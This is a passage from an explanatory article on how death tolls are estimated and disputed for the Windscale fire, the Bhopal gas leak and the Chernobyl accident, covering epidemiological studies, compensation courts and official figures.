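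In one result that pointed the other way, men with higher recorded doses during the fire died of lung cancer at about twice the rate of men with lower doses (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 4.52 times). The difference was barely significant, and a study with many comparisons can produce one such result by chance. For all cancers together, the men at the fire did slightly better than their colleagues, but not significantly.

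McGeoghegan and colleagues found the results reassuring but acknowledged that the study had little statistical power, so it was unlikely to detect a small effect. An extra 1% risk of dying of cancer is large by the standards of radiation protection, but if the fire had given each of the 470 men that added risk, it would have caused about five deaths over half a century, too few to stand out among the cancer deaths in the group.

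### The search for thyroid cancers

Researchers studying the public concentrated on thyroid cancer because the disease is uncommon, the children of 1957 had received the highest thyroid doses, and the excess risk after childhood exposure lasts for decades. For COMARE's 2016 report, Richard McNally, Richard Wakeford and Peter James compared thyroid cancers diagnosed in Cumbria and Lancashire between 1974 and 2012 with those in the rest of England.

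Among people who were under 20 in 1958, Cumbria had 147 cases, and its rate was 29% above that of the rest of England (95% confidence interval 9% to 52%). At the rest of England's rate, there would have been about 114 cases, so the excess was about 33. That is several times too large to be an effect of the fire, because Clarke's estimate implied only about eight cases in the affected parts of Cumbria.

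The ages don't fit either. If the fire had caused the excess, it should have been largest among people born from 1954 to 1958, who were the youngest at the time. Their rate was only 12% above that of the rest of England, and the difference was not statistically significant. COMARE called it "significantly high" in its conclusions, but the interval in its own table runs from 22% below to 61% above. The highest rate in Cumbria, 49% above, was among people born from 1959 to 1963, after the iodine had decayed. Lancashire, which also lay under the plume, had about 22 fewer cases than expected. Something other than the fire must have raised the Cumbrian rate, perhaps differences in diagnosis or registration, or chance.

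Another weakness of the study was that it classified patients by where they lived at diagnosis, up to 55 years after the fire. A child who drank contaminated milk and later moved to London counted as part of the comparison group. COMARE asked for a study that followed people from birth, which McNally and colleagues published in 2024. They traced 56,086 people born in Cumbria between 1950 and 1958, grouped them by the contamination measured around their mothers' homes, and looked for thyroid cancers anywhere in Great Britain from 1981 to 2020.

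The most contaminated area had no cases, but only 643 of the children were born there, and only one case would have been expected at the rate in the least contaminated part of Cumbria. The most contaminated and intermediate areas together had five cases, compared with about seven expected. The upper end of the confidence interval is 1.56 times the comparison rate, so the data are still consistent with about four more cases than expected.

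Clarke's eight cases included people who were older in 1957 and people in less contaminated parts of the county, so the comparison is not exact. Still, most of the eight should have been among young children. McNally and colleagues thought it unlikely that they had missed enough cases to explain the shortfall. They thought it more likely that standard risk coefficients overstate the harm when applied to the sum of many small doses. COMARE (2024) agreed. The result is only weak evidence against the thyroid projection, because the dispute is over a handful of cases.

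The thyroid evidence has less bearing on the projected deaths. If 5% of patients die, Clarke's 60 thyroid cancers account for about three of the 100 deaths. The other 97 or so would be from much more common cancers, in people spread over the whole country, and neither thyroid study covered those cancers.

Seascale, a village 3 km from Windscale, also had an excess of cancer that scientists do not attribute to the fire. Between 1954 and 2001, 14 children and young adults there developed leukaemia or non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a related cancer. COMARE considered this highly unusual and unlikely to be chance, but judged the radiation doses far too small to explain it. The committee thinks the more likely cause is an infection that spread when many newcomers arrived in an isolated rural area, though nobody has identified the infection.

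### Why 100 deaths would not show up

The NRPB's first estimate covered 40 years and the population of the United Kingdom. Ahlstrom puts cancer deaths in the country at almost 153,500 in 2005. If about 150,000 people a year had died of cancer throughout the 40 years, the total would be 6 million, and 100 deaths from the fire would have raised it to 6,000,100. Chance alone could move that total by about 4,800 in either direction, and smoking and better treatment changed it by far more. Even with every death certificate and no mistakes, an epidemiologist could not tell whether the 100 deaths had happened.

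The deaths are hard to detect because they are spread so thinly. At a fatal cancer risk of 5% per sievert, 100 deaths correspond to a collective dose of 2,000 person-sieverts. Shared equally among some 50 million people, that is 0.04 millisieverts each, which adds a one in 500,000 risk of fatal cancer. If all 100 deaths had instead occurred in one town where 2,000 people would otherwise have died of cancer, chance variation would be about 88 deaths either way, and the excess would be just detectable.

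We would therefore expect to find no excess in the national statistics whether the fire killed 100 people or nobody. Ahlstrom made this point clearly, despite the mistake about cases and deaths.

The same statistics cannot rule out much higher claims. Bellona reported that independent experts put the toll at over a thousand, without giving a method, and 1,000 deaths would also be too few to detect against a variation of 4,800. The doses provide a better argument against that figure. At a risk of 5% per sievert, 1,000 deaths would require a collective dose of 20,000 person-sieverts, ten times what a toll of 100 requires, and even the 2007 reconstruction only doubled the estimated release.

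## The Bhopal gas leak of 1984

On the night of December 2, 1984, poisonous gas escaped from a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. When India settled its claims against the factory's American parent company in 1989, the Supreme Court of India assumed about 3,000 deaths. Indian claims courts later accepted 5,295, while Amnesty International and survivors' organizations estimate 22,000 to 25,000. In 2023 the Supreme Court refused to reopen the settlement, without deciding how many people had died.

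### The leak and the first three days

The factory belonged to Union Carbide India Limited, in which the American company Union Carbide Corporation held a 50.9% stake. It made pesticides from methyl isocyanate, a liquid that boils at 39°C and is poisonous to breathe. Dwivedi, Prabhakar and Jain, in *Health Effects of the Toxic Gas Leak*, a report for the Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR), write that water apparently got into a tank holding about 40 tons of the liquid. It heated up and escaped as gas within a couple of hours, and the cold night air kept the cloud near the ground.

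According to Amnesty International's *Clouds of injustice* (2004), plant officials knew soon after midnight that gas might be escaping, but the loud siren did not sound continuously until about 2 a.m. By then thousands of people were running through the streets, some of them into thicker gas.

These victims were easier to recognize than those of the London smog. The pathologist Heeresh Chandra performed more than 100 autopsies in the following days and found waterlogged, cherry-red lungs weighing up to three times as much as normal. With enough time and staff, doctors could have confirmed the early deaths one by one. But the hospitals filled within hours, and by the evening of December 3 families and volunteers were burying and cremating the dead.

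The municipal and burial-ground records that the ICMR later collected show 829 deaths in the affected parts of the city from December 3 to December 6, but the ICMR's own report gives "a conservative estimate of about 2500 deaths". Other early official figures fall in the same range. *Basic Facts & Figures, Numbers of Dead and Injured, Bhopal Disaster*, a list compiled by campaigners, includes official counts of 1,754 and 2,500 for the first three days. An archived encyclopedia article, *Bhopal disaster*, gives 2,259 as the first official toll and 3,787 as a later figure from the state government.

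Amnesty International estimated that 7,000 to 10,000 people died in the first three days, based partly on interviews with people who had handled the bodies. A municipal truck driver said he made between eight and 20 trips on December 3, carrying up to 25 bodies each time, and that up to ten trucks were doing this work. Amnesty calculated from his account that there were at least 1,600 bodies that day, but ten fully loaded trucks making as many trips as his would have carried 2,000 to 5,000. A firewood supplier said more than 7,000 bodies were burned on one trust's five pyres, and cloth merchants said they provided shrouds for at least 10,000 Hindu victims. Witnesses also described army trucks taking bodies to mass graves or to the Narmada River.

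The ICMR report puts the share of Hindus in the worst-hit area at 74%. In their list, the campaigners mistake this for the share of Muslims and argue that the toll must be higher still, because Muslims buried their dead without such shrouds. In any case, the number of shrouds that merchants supplied is only a rough guide to the number families used.

The locations of the registered deaths allow a rough check on the high estimates. Of the 829 registered deaths, 714 were in two municipal wards next to the factory, which had an estimated 32,476 residents. If 7,000 people died and the same share of them lived there, the gas killed almost one in five residents of those wards in three days. With 10,000 deaths it killed more than one in four, and with 3,000 about one in twelve. Any of these rates is possible so close to the tank, and the registers may have missed more deaths in some places than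 in others. But the highest figures would be easier to accept if a household census had found that many people missing.

No such census was possible because so many residents had left. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* describes a second exodus, when the factory restarted to use up its remaining methyl isocyanate, and many of those who left then never came back. Official figures left out anyone who died after fleeing the city. The ICMR's staff began listing households only in January 1985, and if a whole family had died, nobody was left to report their deaths.

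### A settlement based on 3,000 deaths

In 1985 the Indian parliament gave the central government the exclusive right to represent the victims. The government sued Union Carbide Corporation in New York, but the judge sent the case to India. The government then sued in Bhopal, claiming about $3.3 billion. According to the Supreme Court of India's *Union of India & Ors. versus M/s. Union Carbide Corporation & Ors* (2023), a dispute over interim payments reached the Supreme Court, and in February 1989, "possibly with a little nudge from the Court", the two sides settled everything for $470 million without consulting the victims.

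In 1988 the government told a lower court that 2,660 people had died, and by the time of the settlement the figure was about 3,000. In May 1989 the judges explained that they had relied on figures that nobody seemed to dispute, because destitute survivors needed money quickly and a trial might last for years. They called the amount a broad estimate and did not claim to have established a toll. At that point doctors had assessed fewer than 10% of the people claiming for injuries, according to N. D. Jayaprakash, co-convener of a group that supports the survivors, in *Why Victims of the 1984 Bhopal Gas Tragedy Are Yet to Find Closure* (The Wire, 2023).

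The toll had less influence on the sum than one might expect. The judges divided the settlement, worth about 7.5 billion rupees, into notional shares. They set aside roughly 5 billion for deaths and serious injuries together, and the injuries took up 4.3 billion of that. This leaves about 700 million rupees for the dead:

700 million rupees ÷ 3,000 deaths ≈ 233,000 rupees per death (about $15,000)

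Assuming 5,295 deaths at the same rate would have added only 7% to the settlement. Assuming 25,000 would have added almost 70%.

The judges wrote that they would review the settlement if the number of deaths or disabilities became large enough to undermine its "basic assumptions". In 1991, however, the court upheld the settlement and held that the Indian government should make up the difference if the fund ran short. It also told the government to insure about 100,000 people who had no symptoms yet but might fall ill over the next eight years. The government never bought the insurance. After the ruling, a higher toll would cost Union Carbide nothing unless the court changed its mind, but it could cost the government a good deal.

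### How the claims courts counted

Special claims courts under the Welfare Commissioner decided individual cases from 1992 to 2004. They received more than a million claims, awarded compensation to about 573,000 people and certified 5,295 deaths. The death total depends heavily on what the courts would accept as proof.

To claim for a death, a family had to prove to the court that their relative had died and that the gas was the cause. Relatives of someone buried in a mass grave might have no autopsy report, and where a whole household had died, nobody was left to apply. In later cases, the main difficulty was proving the cause. Tuberculosis, for instance, was three times as common in the worst-affected areas as in India as a whole, but a court could not tell from a diagnosis alone whether gas-damaged lungs had made the disease fatal. Even the ICMR's researchers, who followed up each death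 in their study, recorded "unknown" more often than any other cause for men who died in 1986. Japanese panels later had to decide similar questions about cause for people evacuated from around Fukushima.

The courts relied on medical records from the period after the leak, but most patients had never received copies of theirs. Jayaprakash writes that the courts did not have the ICMR's findings either. Amnesty International reported in 2004 that families had filed about 15,000 death claims and that the government had accepted just over 5,000.

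An injury was much easier to prove. According to a government affidavit that the Supreme Court cites, people received 50,000 rupees just for having been in a gas-affected area that night. If a man lived near the factory, coughed for three years and died in 1987, his widow could prove his address but perhaps not what killed him, so she might have had enough evidence only for an injury award. If the court paid her for the injury, the official totals would include him among the injured rather than the dead.

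This probably explains part of the gap between the certified toll and the state government's figure. *Compensation to Bhopal gas victims*, an article by Sarangi, an activist at a clinic for survivors, reports that Madhya Pradesh told the Supreme Court in 2011 that 15,342 people had died, based on claims registered up to 1997. That is 10,047 more than the certified toll. The additional deaths are presumably ones that families reported but the courts did not accept as caused by the gas. Some of those families may have received money for an injury instead. Other state documents give 15,248 or about 16,000 deaths.

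Sarangi also points out that in 2010 the government approved pensions for 5,000 women widowed by the disaster. Women and children also died in large numbers, so 5,000 widows are hard to reconcile with only 5,295 deaths. The pension officials may have accepted weaker evidence than the courts did, but that would also show how much an official toll depends on why officials collect it.

The certified toll kept rising slowly after the courts had finished most of their work. A Welfare Commissioner's report cited by The Hindu put it at 5,479 deaths as of December 15, 2022, up from 5,295 in 2010. Survivors' organizations quoted in The Week's *Bhopal gas tragedy* say the 2010 figure leaves out everyone who died after 1997, 13 years after the leak, so the increase doesn't mean that officials were tracking new deaths. None of the death counts includes lost pregnancies, which the ICMR put at 3,500 more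 than normal between 1984 and 1989, according to Sarangi.

### The ICMR's ten-year study

For its study, the ICMR registered 80,021 people in affected wards and 15,931 in wards where nobody had reported symptoms. Its staff visited them repeatedly to ask about illnesses and deaths, so the study did not depend on anyone filing a claim. They graded the affected wards by the number of registered deaths in the first days after the leak, since nobody had measured the gas.

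| Area | Estimated residents, 1984 | Registered deaths, December 3–6 | Male deaths per 1,000, December 4–31 | Male deaths per 1,000 per year, 1985–93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely affected | 32,476 | 714 | 12.6 | 3.4 to 7.4 |
| Moderately affected | 71,917 | 96 | 0.79 | 3.2 to 6.5 |
| Mildly affected | 416,869 | 19 | 0.1 | 2.5 to 6.1, then 9.8 in 1993 |
| Unaffected | 311,642 | 2 | 0.35 | 1.9 to 3.9 |

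The rates for women were similar. Dwivedi and colleagues concluded that mortality fell over time in every area but generally remained higher in the affected ones. They had no clear explanation for the 1993 jump in the mildly affected area, beyond very high death rates among the elderly.

The study ended in 1994. Amnesty International says the government stopped it without explanation. Down To Earth's *Gassing the truth* quotes the research center's former director as saying that the ICMR took all the findings and computer discs when it left. The report came out only in 2004. A state agency, the Centre for Rehabilitation Studies, continued the surveys with different methods, and a new national institute, NIREH, later took them over. They were still running in 2016, according to NIREH's *Annual Report 2015-2016*.

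In a master's thesis at Emory University, *Delayed Mortality Related to the Bhopal Gas Disaster, 1984-1994*, Van Meter (2016) used the ICMR's data to estimate excess deaths. The mildly affected and unaffected areas had similar death rates at first, so Van Meter combined them into one comparison group. In 1985 and 1986, about 6.8 people per 1,000 died each year in the severely affected sample, against 3.5 in the comparison group. Over the next two years the annual rates were 3.4 and 2.5 respectively, and by 1991–93 they were almost the same.

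Van Meter found significant excess mortality only up to the end of 1986, about 727 deaths in the severely and moderately affected areas. That figure leaves out December 3, the deadliest day, because the ICMR's data begin on December 4. Adding Van Meter's low estimate of 3,000 deaths for that day gives a total of about 3,700.

This figure is probably too low. Van Meter treated the mildly affected area as part of the comparison group, which ruled out finding any excess deaths there, although four-fifths of the people in the affected wards lived in it. The researchers had also lost track of about half of the severely affected group by the early 1990s. If the sickest people moved away to live with relatives, their deaths would be missing. And ten years is too short to detect most cancers.

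### Where the figure of 25,000 comes from

Amnesty International's total of 22,000 to 25,000 deaths is the sum of two estimates. The first is 7,000 to 10,000 early deaths. The second is at least 15,000 deaths between 1985 and 2003, which it calculated by applying the difference between the ICMR's death rates in affected and unaffected areas to population figures from the 1981 census. Twenty years later, Amnesty International's *Bhopal* (2024) still gave "at least 22,000" and added that people were continuing to die from the effects of the gas.

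The survivors' organizations use some of the same data. Sarangi cites two findings in support of an estimate of "close to 25,000" deaths: an ICMR figure of 12,167 deaths up to 1993, and a finding by the Centre for Rehabilitation Studies that at least one person a day was still dying of the gas in 2000. These are not enough to reach that estimate, because one death a day for the 18 years from 1994 to 2011 adds 6,570 deaths, for a total of 18,737.

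A figure in The Week suggests what is missing. There, survivors' organizations cite the same ICMR study for 9,667 deaths, exactly 2,500 fewer than Sarangi's 12,167. Since 2,500 is also the ICMR's estimate for the first days, the larger number is probably the sum of 2,500 early deaths and 9,667 later ones. Survivors' groups believe that about 8,000 people died in the first days. Putting that number in place of the 2,500, and using the organizations' figure of 370 excess deaths in 2000 for every year from 1994 to 2009, gives:

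8,000 + 9,667 + (16 × 370) = 23,587

That is close to the total of more than 23,000 that the organizations now use. Starting from 10,000 early deaths would give about 25,600. The organizations may have done the calculation differently, but any calculation that gives such a total must include a high figure for the first days, thousands of deaths over the next nine years, and excess deaths that continued long afterward.

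The weakest part is the figure of 9,667 deaths over nine years. It amounts to 1,074 deaths a year, or about two for every 1,000 people in the affected wards, where the normal death rate was between two and four per 1,000. Even if the wards closest to the factory had an excess of four deaths per 1,000 (severely affected wards) or three per 1,000 (moderately affected wards) every year for nine years, they would account for only about 3,100 deaths. At least two-thirds of the deaths must therefore come from the mildly affected wards.

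The evidence for the mildly affected area is thin. The ICMR drew its sample from only four of the area's 29 wards, the four with registered deaths from the gas, and followed nobody in the other 25, where about 350,000 people lived. Each death in the sample stands for about 23 in the whole area, so a few deaths from other causes can become hundreds in the projection. The sample was also older than the unaffected one, so it would be expected to have more deaths even without the gas. By Van Meter's breakdown, 5.0% of the mildly affected sample were 60 or over, compared with 3.6% of the unaffected sample.

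By 1992, death rates at most ages were lower in the severely affected area than in the moderately and mildly affected ones. If the gas was still killing people years later, we would expect the highest rates where exposure had been worst. The frailest people near the factory may have already died or moved away, but the pattern still does little to support a large late toll in the outer wards.

The third assumption rests on a single year, 2000, for which the organizations cite 370 excess deaths. An average over several years would be safer. A 2018 study mentioned by Amnesty International found death rates 28% higher in the exposed population, which is some evidence of a lasting effect. If the normal rate were four per 1,000, that would mean almost 600 extra deaths a year in the affected wards, more than the survivors' figure. But people in those wards differ from other residents of Bhopal in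 ways besides their exposure to the gas. Some live beside the abandoned factory, where chemical waste has contaminated the groundwater. Deaths from that water may be the company's responsibility, but they should not be counted in the gas leak's toll.

| Deaths | Who gave the figure, and when | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| 829 | Municipal and burial records, 1984 | Deaths registered on December 3–6 |
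| About 2,500 | ICMR | Estimate for the first days |
| 2,660 | Indian government, 1988 | Figure given to a court |
| About 3,000 | Supreme Court, 1989 | Assumption behind the settlement |
| About 3,700 | Van Meter, 2016 | Excess deaths to 1986, plus an assumed 3,000 on the first day |
| 5,295 | Indian government, 2010 | Certified deaths |
| 5,479 | Welfare Commissioner, December 2022 | Certified deaths |
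| 8,489 | A 2017 paper cited in The Week | Statistical model of deaths from 1984 to 1993 |
| 15,342 | Madhya Pradesh, 2011 | Based on claims registered up to 1997 |
| At least 22,000 | Amnesty International, 2024 | Early deaths from witnesses, later ones extrapolated |
| Close to 25,000 | Sarangi, 2012 | Extrapolated from several studies |

The true toll was very likely higher than the certified one, because the claims courts could not count families that died together and rejected most applicants. A toll near 25,000 is much harder to support, because it requires both the highest estimates for the first days and a large, lasting excess of deaths in wards where hardly anyone had died at the time.

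### The Supreme Court's refusal in 2023

In June 2010 a court in Bhopal convicted Union Carbide India and seven Indian citizens of causing death by negligence, and sentenced the men to only two years in prison. The public anger that followed pushed the Indian government to ask the Supreme Court that December to increase the 1989 settlement. The government used a curative petition, a last resort after every other appeal, and argued that the settlement rested on wrong numbers. It counted 5,295 deaths, where the court had assumed 3,000, and 527,894 minor injuries, where the court had assumed 50,000.

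The survivors' organizations joined the case but objected to the government's figures. They wanted at least $8.1 billion, about seven times what the government was asking for. Ministers discussed the death toll in January 2012 and decided to leave it at 5,295, although the chief minister of Madhya Pradesh had just written to the prime minister with a figure of 15,248. According to Van Meter's thesis, a minister later raised the official toll to 22,917 after five survivors went on hunger strike. If so, the government never added the new figure to the petition. Rachna Dhingra, of the Bhopal Group for Information and Action, told The Week that officials had promised at least four times to correct the figures but had not done so.

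Union Carbide's lawyer, Harish Salve, argued that the company had paid in full without any court finding it liable, and that the settlement had no clause for reopening it. If the judges set it aside, he said, the government would have to return the $470 million with interest and prove its case at trial. He also said that only the number of minor injuries had changed much, because the government had classified injuries generously.

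On March 14, 2023, five judges dismissed the petition. They held that only fraud could void a settlement, and the government had not alleged fraud. The government wanted to keep the settlement but increase the amount, a request the judges said had "no foundations in any known legal principle". It had also waited two decades and had opposed victims' earlier attempts to reopen the case. In 1991 the court had ordered the government to buy insurance. The judges called its failure to do so "gross negligence" and said it could not pass the cost on to Union Carbide.

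The death toll hardly entered into the judges' reasoning. They wrote that even if more people had been affected than the court had assumed, there had been enough money to pay them. Interest and a stronger dollar had increased the fund to more than 30 billion rupees, and 500 million were still unspent. Jayaprakash disputes that this made the settlement adequate. The court had calculated it for 105,000 victims, but the claims courts divided it among more than 573,000, so the average payment was about 52,000 rupees instead of 285,000.

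The claims courts' standards of proof eventually helped Union Carbide. Most victims had received small awards for minor injuries, so the fund covered everyone with money left over, and the judges took the surplus as evidence that the settlement had been sufficient. If the courts had accepted all 15,342 deaths in the state's filing and compensated them at the rate implied in 1989, the awards for deaths alone would have come to about 3.6 billion rupees, almost half of the original settlement.

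### The dispute since the ruling

Dow Chemical, which bought Union Carbide in 2001, says in its *Government of India Curative Petition* that the ruling officially ended the matter. It also says it has no connection to the disaster because it became a shareholder more than 16 years later. Union Carbide still defends the settlement as fair and promotes the theory on its website that sabotage caused the leak. Amnesty International calls that theory discredited. The criminal case against Union Carbide remains open. Dow first appeared before the court in Bhopal in October 2023, after seven summonses, and denied that the court had authority over it.

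In January 2025 officials moved 337 tonnes of hazardous waste from the factory to an incinerator at Pithampur, also in Madhya Pradesh, and the burning finished by June, according to IANS's *Bhopal gas tragedy survivors hold torch march, demand justice* (2026). Survivors' organizations want the authorities to disclose what the incinerator released into the air, soil and water. Sharma reported this month in *Bhopal Gas Tragedy* (2026) that around 150,000 victims are still under treatment, and a committee found that 92% of posts in the hospitals treating them were vacant.

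On December 3, 2026, the 42nd anniversary, survivors marched to the factory again. According to IANS's *MP* (2026), they called for a national medical commission to oversee their treatment, and Dhingra demanded compensation for harm to the health of survivors' children. If the government agreed to pay compensation, it would have to decide claims from people who were not yet born when the gas escaped.

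## Chernobyl: deaths of identified people

On April 26, 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine and released radioactive material for about ten days. Counts of identified victims range from 30 to just over 60, depending on which later deaths they include beyond the roughly 30 in 1986. Ukraine has paid benefits to more than 36,000 women as widows of men who suffered from the accident.

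### The deaths of 1986

The main source for the short list is the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR). Its *Health effects due to radiation from the Chernobyl accident* (2011) reports that two workers died in the immediate aftermath from injuries unrelated to radiation. One was Valery Khodymchuk, whose body was never recovered. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *United in tragedy* (2025) describes his symbolic burial in a Moscow cemetery ten years later. The other was Volodymyr Shashenok, an engineer. His widow recalled in The Moscow Times' *Widows Recall the Painful Days After Chernobyl* that she found "a swollen blister" at the hospital instead of her husband.

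About 600 people worked at the site on the first day. Doctors examined 237 of them for acute radiation syndrome, or radiation sickness, which follows a very large dose received in a short time. They confirmed it in 104 patients within several days and in another 30 later. Of these 134 patients, 28 died within four months, which brings the toll for 1986 to 30. (Newspapers often give 31, as McDowell News' *Disaster's Grip Lingers* did for the 40th anniversary this year.)

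Doctors had little trouble establishing what killed the 28, because few other causes produce the same combination of effects as radiation sickness. The bone marrow stops making enough blood cells, infections and bleeding follow, and the patient's white blood cells contain many damaged chromosomes. Most of the 28 also had severe radiation burns.

Even in these cases, radiation was not always the only cause of death. Surgeons gave 13 patients bone marrow transplants, and 12 of them died. Specialists later judged that up to three of the 12 had died partly because the transplant was inappropriate. Their deaths still belong in the toll, because they would not have been given transplants without the accident.

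### Deaths among the survivors

Between 1987 and 2006, 19 of the 106 surviving patients died. Six died of sudden cardiac arrest, five of cancers (mostly of the blood), seven of other diseases, including tuberculosis and cirrhosis, and one of an injury. UNSCEAR concluded that the causes were "usually not associated with radiation exposure", and noted that the patients' average age had risen from about 35 to 54.

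Some totals include all 19 anyway. *Chernobyl*, a September 2005 announcement by the World Health Organization, put the deaths directly attributed to radiation at fewer than 50. That figure probably combines the 28 deaths of 1986 with the 19 later ones, which makes 47. If so, "directly attributed to radiation" was too strong, because the total included a death from an injury and two from tuberculosis.

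Four deaths from blood cancers are the strongest candidates for the list, because high doses of radiation are known to cause such cancers. A rough comparison gives a similar number. Among the 103 workers whom doctors had examined without confirming radiation sickness, 14 died over the same 20 years. At that rate, 14 or 15 of the 106 survivors would have died, four or five fewer than actually did. But chance could easily produce a difference of that size, and doctors had lost track of about a fifth of the patients in Ukraine. The comparison group had also received some radiation, in some cases almost a gray.

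### Why thyroid cancer is on the list

No laboratory test can yet distinguish a cancer caused by radiation from any other cancer. UNSCEAR therefore attributes cancers to the accident only if they are clearly more common in an exposed group than in a similar unexposed group, and if the increase fits what scientists know from other exposed populations. The evidence is stronger if the increase is larger at higher doses.

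Thyroid cancer in children met this standard easily. As at Windscale, the main danger to children was iodine-131 in milk, but at Chernobyl the authorities were slow to act and the doses were much higher. Evacuated children and adolescents received an average thyroid dose of about 900 milligray. The normal rate of thyroid cancer in children under ten is two to four cases per million a year. In Belarus the rate was about ten times higher in 1991–95 than in the five-year periods before and after.

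The rate then fell among children born after 1986, who never drank the contaminated milk. Some of the increase could have come from doctors looking harder for the disease, but that would have raised the rate among the later-born children too.

The number of cases kept growing as these children became adults. UNSCEAR knew of fewer than 1,800 cases in 2000. The total had reached 6,848 by 2005, and UNSCEAR's *Evaluation of data on thyroid cancer* (2018) counted 19,233 by 2015. These figures cover people in Belarus, Ukraine and the four most contaminated regions of Russia who were under 18 at the time of the accident.

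Much of this growth has other causes. Thyroid cancer becomes more common with age, and ultrasound finds small tumors that doctors would once have missed. In one study, researchers repeatedly screened the thyroids of 12,514 Ukrainians exposed as children and found about 100 new cancers per 100,000 people a year, compared with about three among Ukrainians of the same age in general. The participants had received higher doses than average, but at the risk the researchers measured, those doses would have only about doubled the rate. Screening must account for most of the rest.

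To estimate how many of the cases were due to radiation, UNSCEAR took the average thyroid dose of children in contaminated areas who were not evacuated, 0.17 gray. It combined this with a risk estimate from the screening studies, in which each gray added twice the normal rate of thyroid cancer:

increase over the normal rate = 2 × 0.17 = 0.34

share of cases due to radiation = 0.34 ÷ (1 + 0.34) ≈ 0.25

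Radiation added 34 cases for every 100 that would have occurred anyway, so it caused about a quarter of the 19,233 cases, or about 4,800. UNSCEAR's uncertainty range runs at least from 7% to 50%, or from about 1,300 to 9,600 cases.

The figure of a quarter may be too high for the whole group, because the 19,233 cases come from all of Belarus and Ukraine, and most people there received much lower doses than people in the contaminated areas. But an earlier study that UNSCEAR cites attributed to the accident about 30% of thyroid cancers in Ukraine and 60% in Belarus for the years up to 2001.

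### The 15 thyroid deaths

Few of these patients have died of the disease. In 2005 the WHO reported at least nine deaths, and UNSCEAR later raised the number to 15 for the period up to 2005. The 2018 evaluation repeated that figure, although the number of cases had almost tripled. The count therefore leaves out any deaths after 2005.

Fifteen deaths among 6,848 patients is about 0.2%, far below the 5% that British scientists assumed for Windscale. Chernobyl's patients were young, screening found many tumors early, and some had received their diagnosis only shortly before the count ended.

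The figure also includes every fatal case in the group, whether or not radiation caused it. If radiation caused half of the cancers and these were no more deadly than the others, it accounts for seven or eight of the 15 deaths. The 15 are deaths of identifiable patients, but nobody has traced each one to the accident, so they are not confirmed in the same sense as the 28 deaths from radiation sickness.

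| Deaths included | Total |
|---|---|
| Explosion (2) and radiation sickness in 1986 (28) | 30 |
| The same, plus 15 thyroid cancer deaths | 45 |
| The same, plus four blood cancer deaths among the survivors | 49 |
| Radiation-sickness patients only, all deaths to 2006 (28 + 19) | 47 |
| Explosion, radiation-sickness patients to 2006 and thyroid cancer | 64 |

The figure of 4,000 deaths that often appears beside these totals is a projection.

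### The deaths that cannot qualify

None of the totals includes a death from any other cancer among the general public. The 6.4 million people who stayed in the contaminated areas received an average of about 9 millisieverts over 20 years, compared with about 50 from natural background radiation. UNSCEAR wrote that any increase in cancer at such doses would be too small to detect.

Whether a rise in cancer can be detected depends as much on the disease as on the dose. A million children under ten would normally have about 15 cases of thyroid cancer over five years, and a tenfold rise would bring that to 150. The same 135 extra cases would not be noticeable among 20,000 cases of common adult cancers. A child with thyroid cancer can therefore contribute to an official finding, but a man with lung cancer almost never can, even if the radiation harmed both.

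The 530,000 clean-up workers are a harder case because they received much higher doses, about 117 millisieverts on average. Some studies found more leukaemia among them, but UNSCEAR called the evidence inconclusive. In a Russian study of 60,910 workers, 1,728 died of cardiovascular disease between 1991 and 1998, and the risk rose with dose. If radiation was the reason for that rise, the study's risk estimate and the men's average dose imply that it caused about 95 of those deaths (statistical range roughly 30 to 160). Adding 95 deaths would more than double any total in the table.

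UNSCEAR left these deaths out because the researchers had not adjusted for smoking, obesity or alcohol. A smaller study of Estonian workers found no link between dose and cardiovascular disease, and in the Russian group, surprisingly, heart attacks did not become more frequent with dose. The exclusion was reasonable on that evidence, but it means only that nobody has shown that radiation caused these deaths. A reader who sees a toll of 45 or 64 could easily conclude that radiation killed nobody else.

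### The benefit registers and Ukraine's widows

The Soviet government began registering clean-up workers and residents of the most contaminated areas soon after the accident. After 1991, Belarus, Russia and Ukraine kept separate registers, with different rules on who could register and what compensation they received. These registers held nearly five million people by the time of UNSCEAR's 2011 report. UNSCEAR noted concerns that, because registration brings benefits, many people were on the registers inappropriately. The numbers were still rising two decades after the accident.

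Most of these entries contain no information about deaths. For example, prm.ua's *Anniversary of the Chernobyl accident* (2026) reports that 637,013 living pensioners in Ukraine had the status of Chernobyl victims on January 1, 2026.

Ukrainian families have to go to an expert medical commission to have an illness or death linked to the accident. Guidance from 2025, *Встановлення причинного зв'язку захворювання, інвалідності та смерті з дією іонізуючого випромінювання* ("Establishing the causal link of illness, disability and death with the action of ionizing radiation"), explains the rules. The commissions work from a 1997 health ministry order on the diseases they may link to the accident. Applicants need official status as a clean-up worker or victim, but the law allows a commission to confirm the link even if nobody measured the person's dose. Without a dose, a commission cannot calculate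 how likely it is that radiation caused a particular cancer.

The order also covers "other harmful factors" of the accident besides radiation. The commissions are still working. *Structure and characteristics of the Chernobyl NPP accident survivors reasons of death* (Sushko, Kolosynska and colleagues, 2025) examines deaths that the central commission considered between 2013 and 2024.

In 2005 Ukraine was paying benefits to 19,000 families because officials considered their breadwinner's death possibly related to the accident. A later figure, 36,525 widows, is the most quoted. A photo caption in the BBC's *The true toll of the Chernobyl disaster* says their husbands "have died as a result" of the disaster. But the article's text, as quoted in *How many victims after the Chernobyl disaster?*, says only that the husbands "suffered as a result" of it.

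The difference matters because a man can suffer from the accident and die of something else. The Donetsk Regional State Administration describes a survivor's pension for dependants of anyone "who belonged to those affected", which depends on the dead person's status and not the cause of death. If some of the 36,525 widows qualified in this way, their husbands' deaths were not certified as caused by the accident. The figure also leaves out women who died, men without wives, and men whose widows have since died.

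Scientists mainly object that many men in such a large group would have died and left widows even without the accident. In the Russian study, 4,995 of the workers, or about 8%, died of all causes in eight years. At that rate, about 43,000 of the 530,000 clean-up workers in the three countries would have died in eight years, even if radiation had killed none of them. To show that the accident raised the number of deaths, researchers would have to compare the workers with similar men who did not work on the clean-up, which the commissions do not do.

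Money also complicates the lists. Families have a reason to apply, and a commission that doubts a claim has to consider what refusal would do to a sick man's widow. The state, however, has a reason to limit claims. OSW (2016), a commentary by the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, estimated that paying the benefits in full would take more than 10% of Ukraine's public spending, so the government pays only part of them. Ukraine's rules are more likely to make the count too high, whereas Bhopal's stricter standard of proof probably made its certified toll too low.

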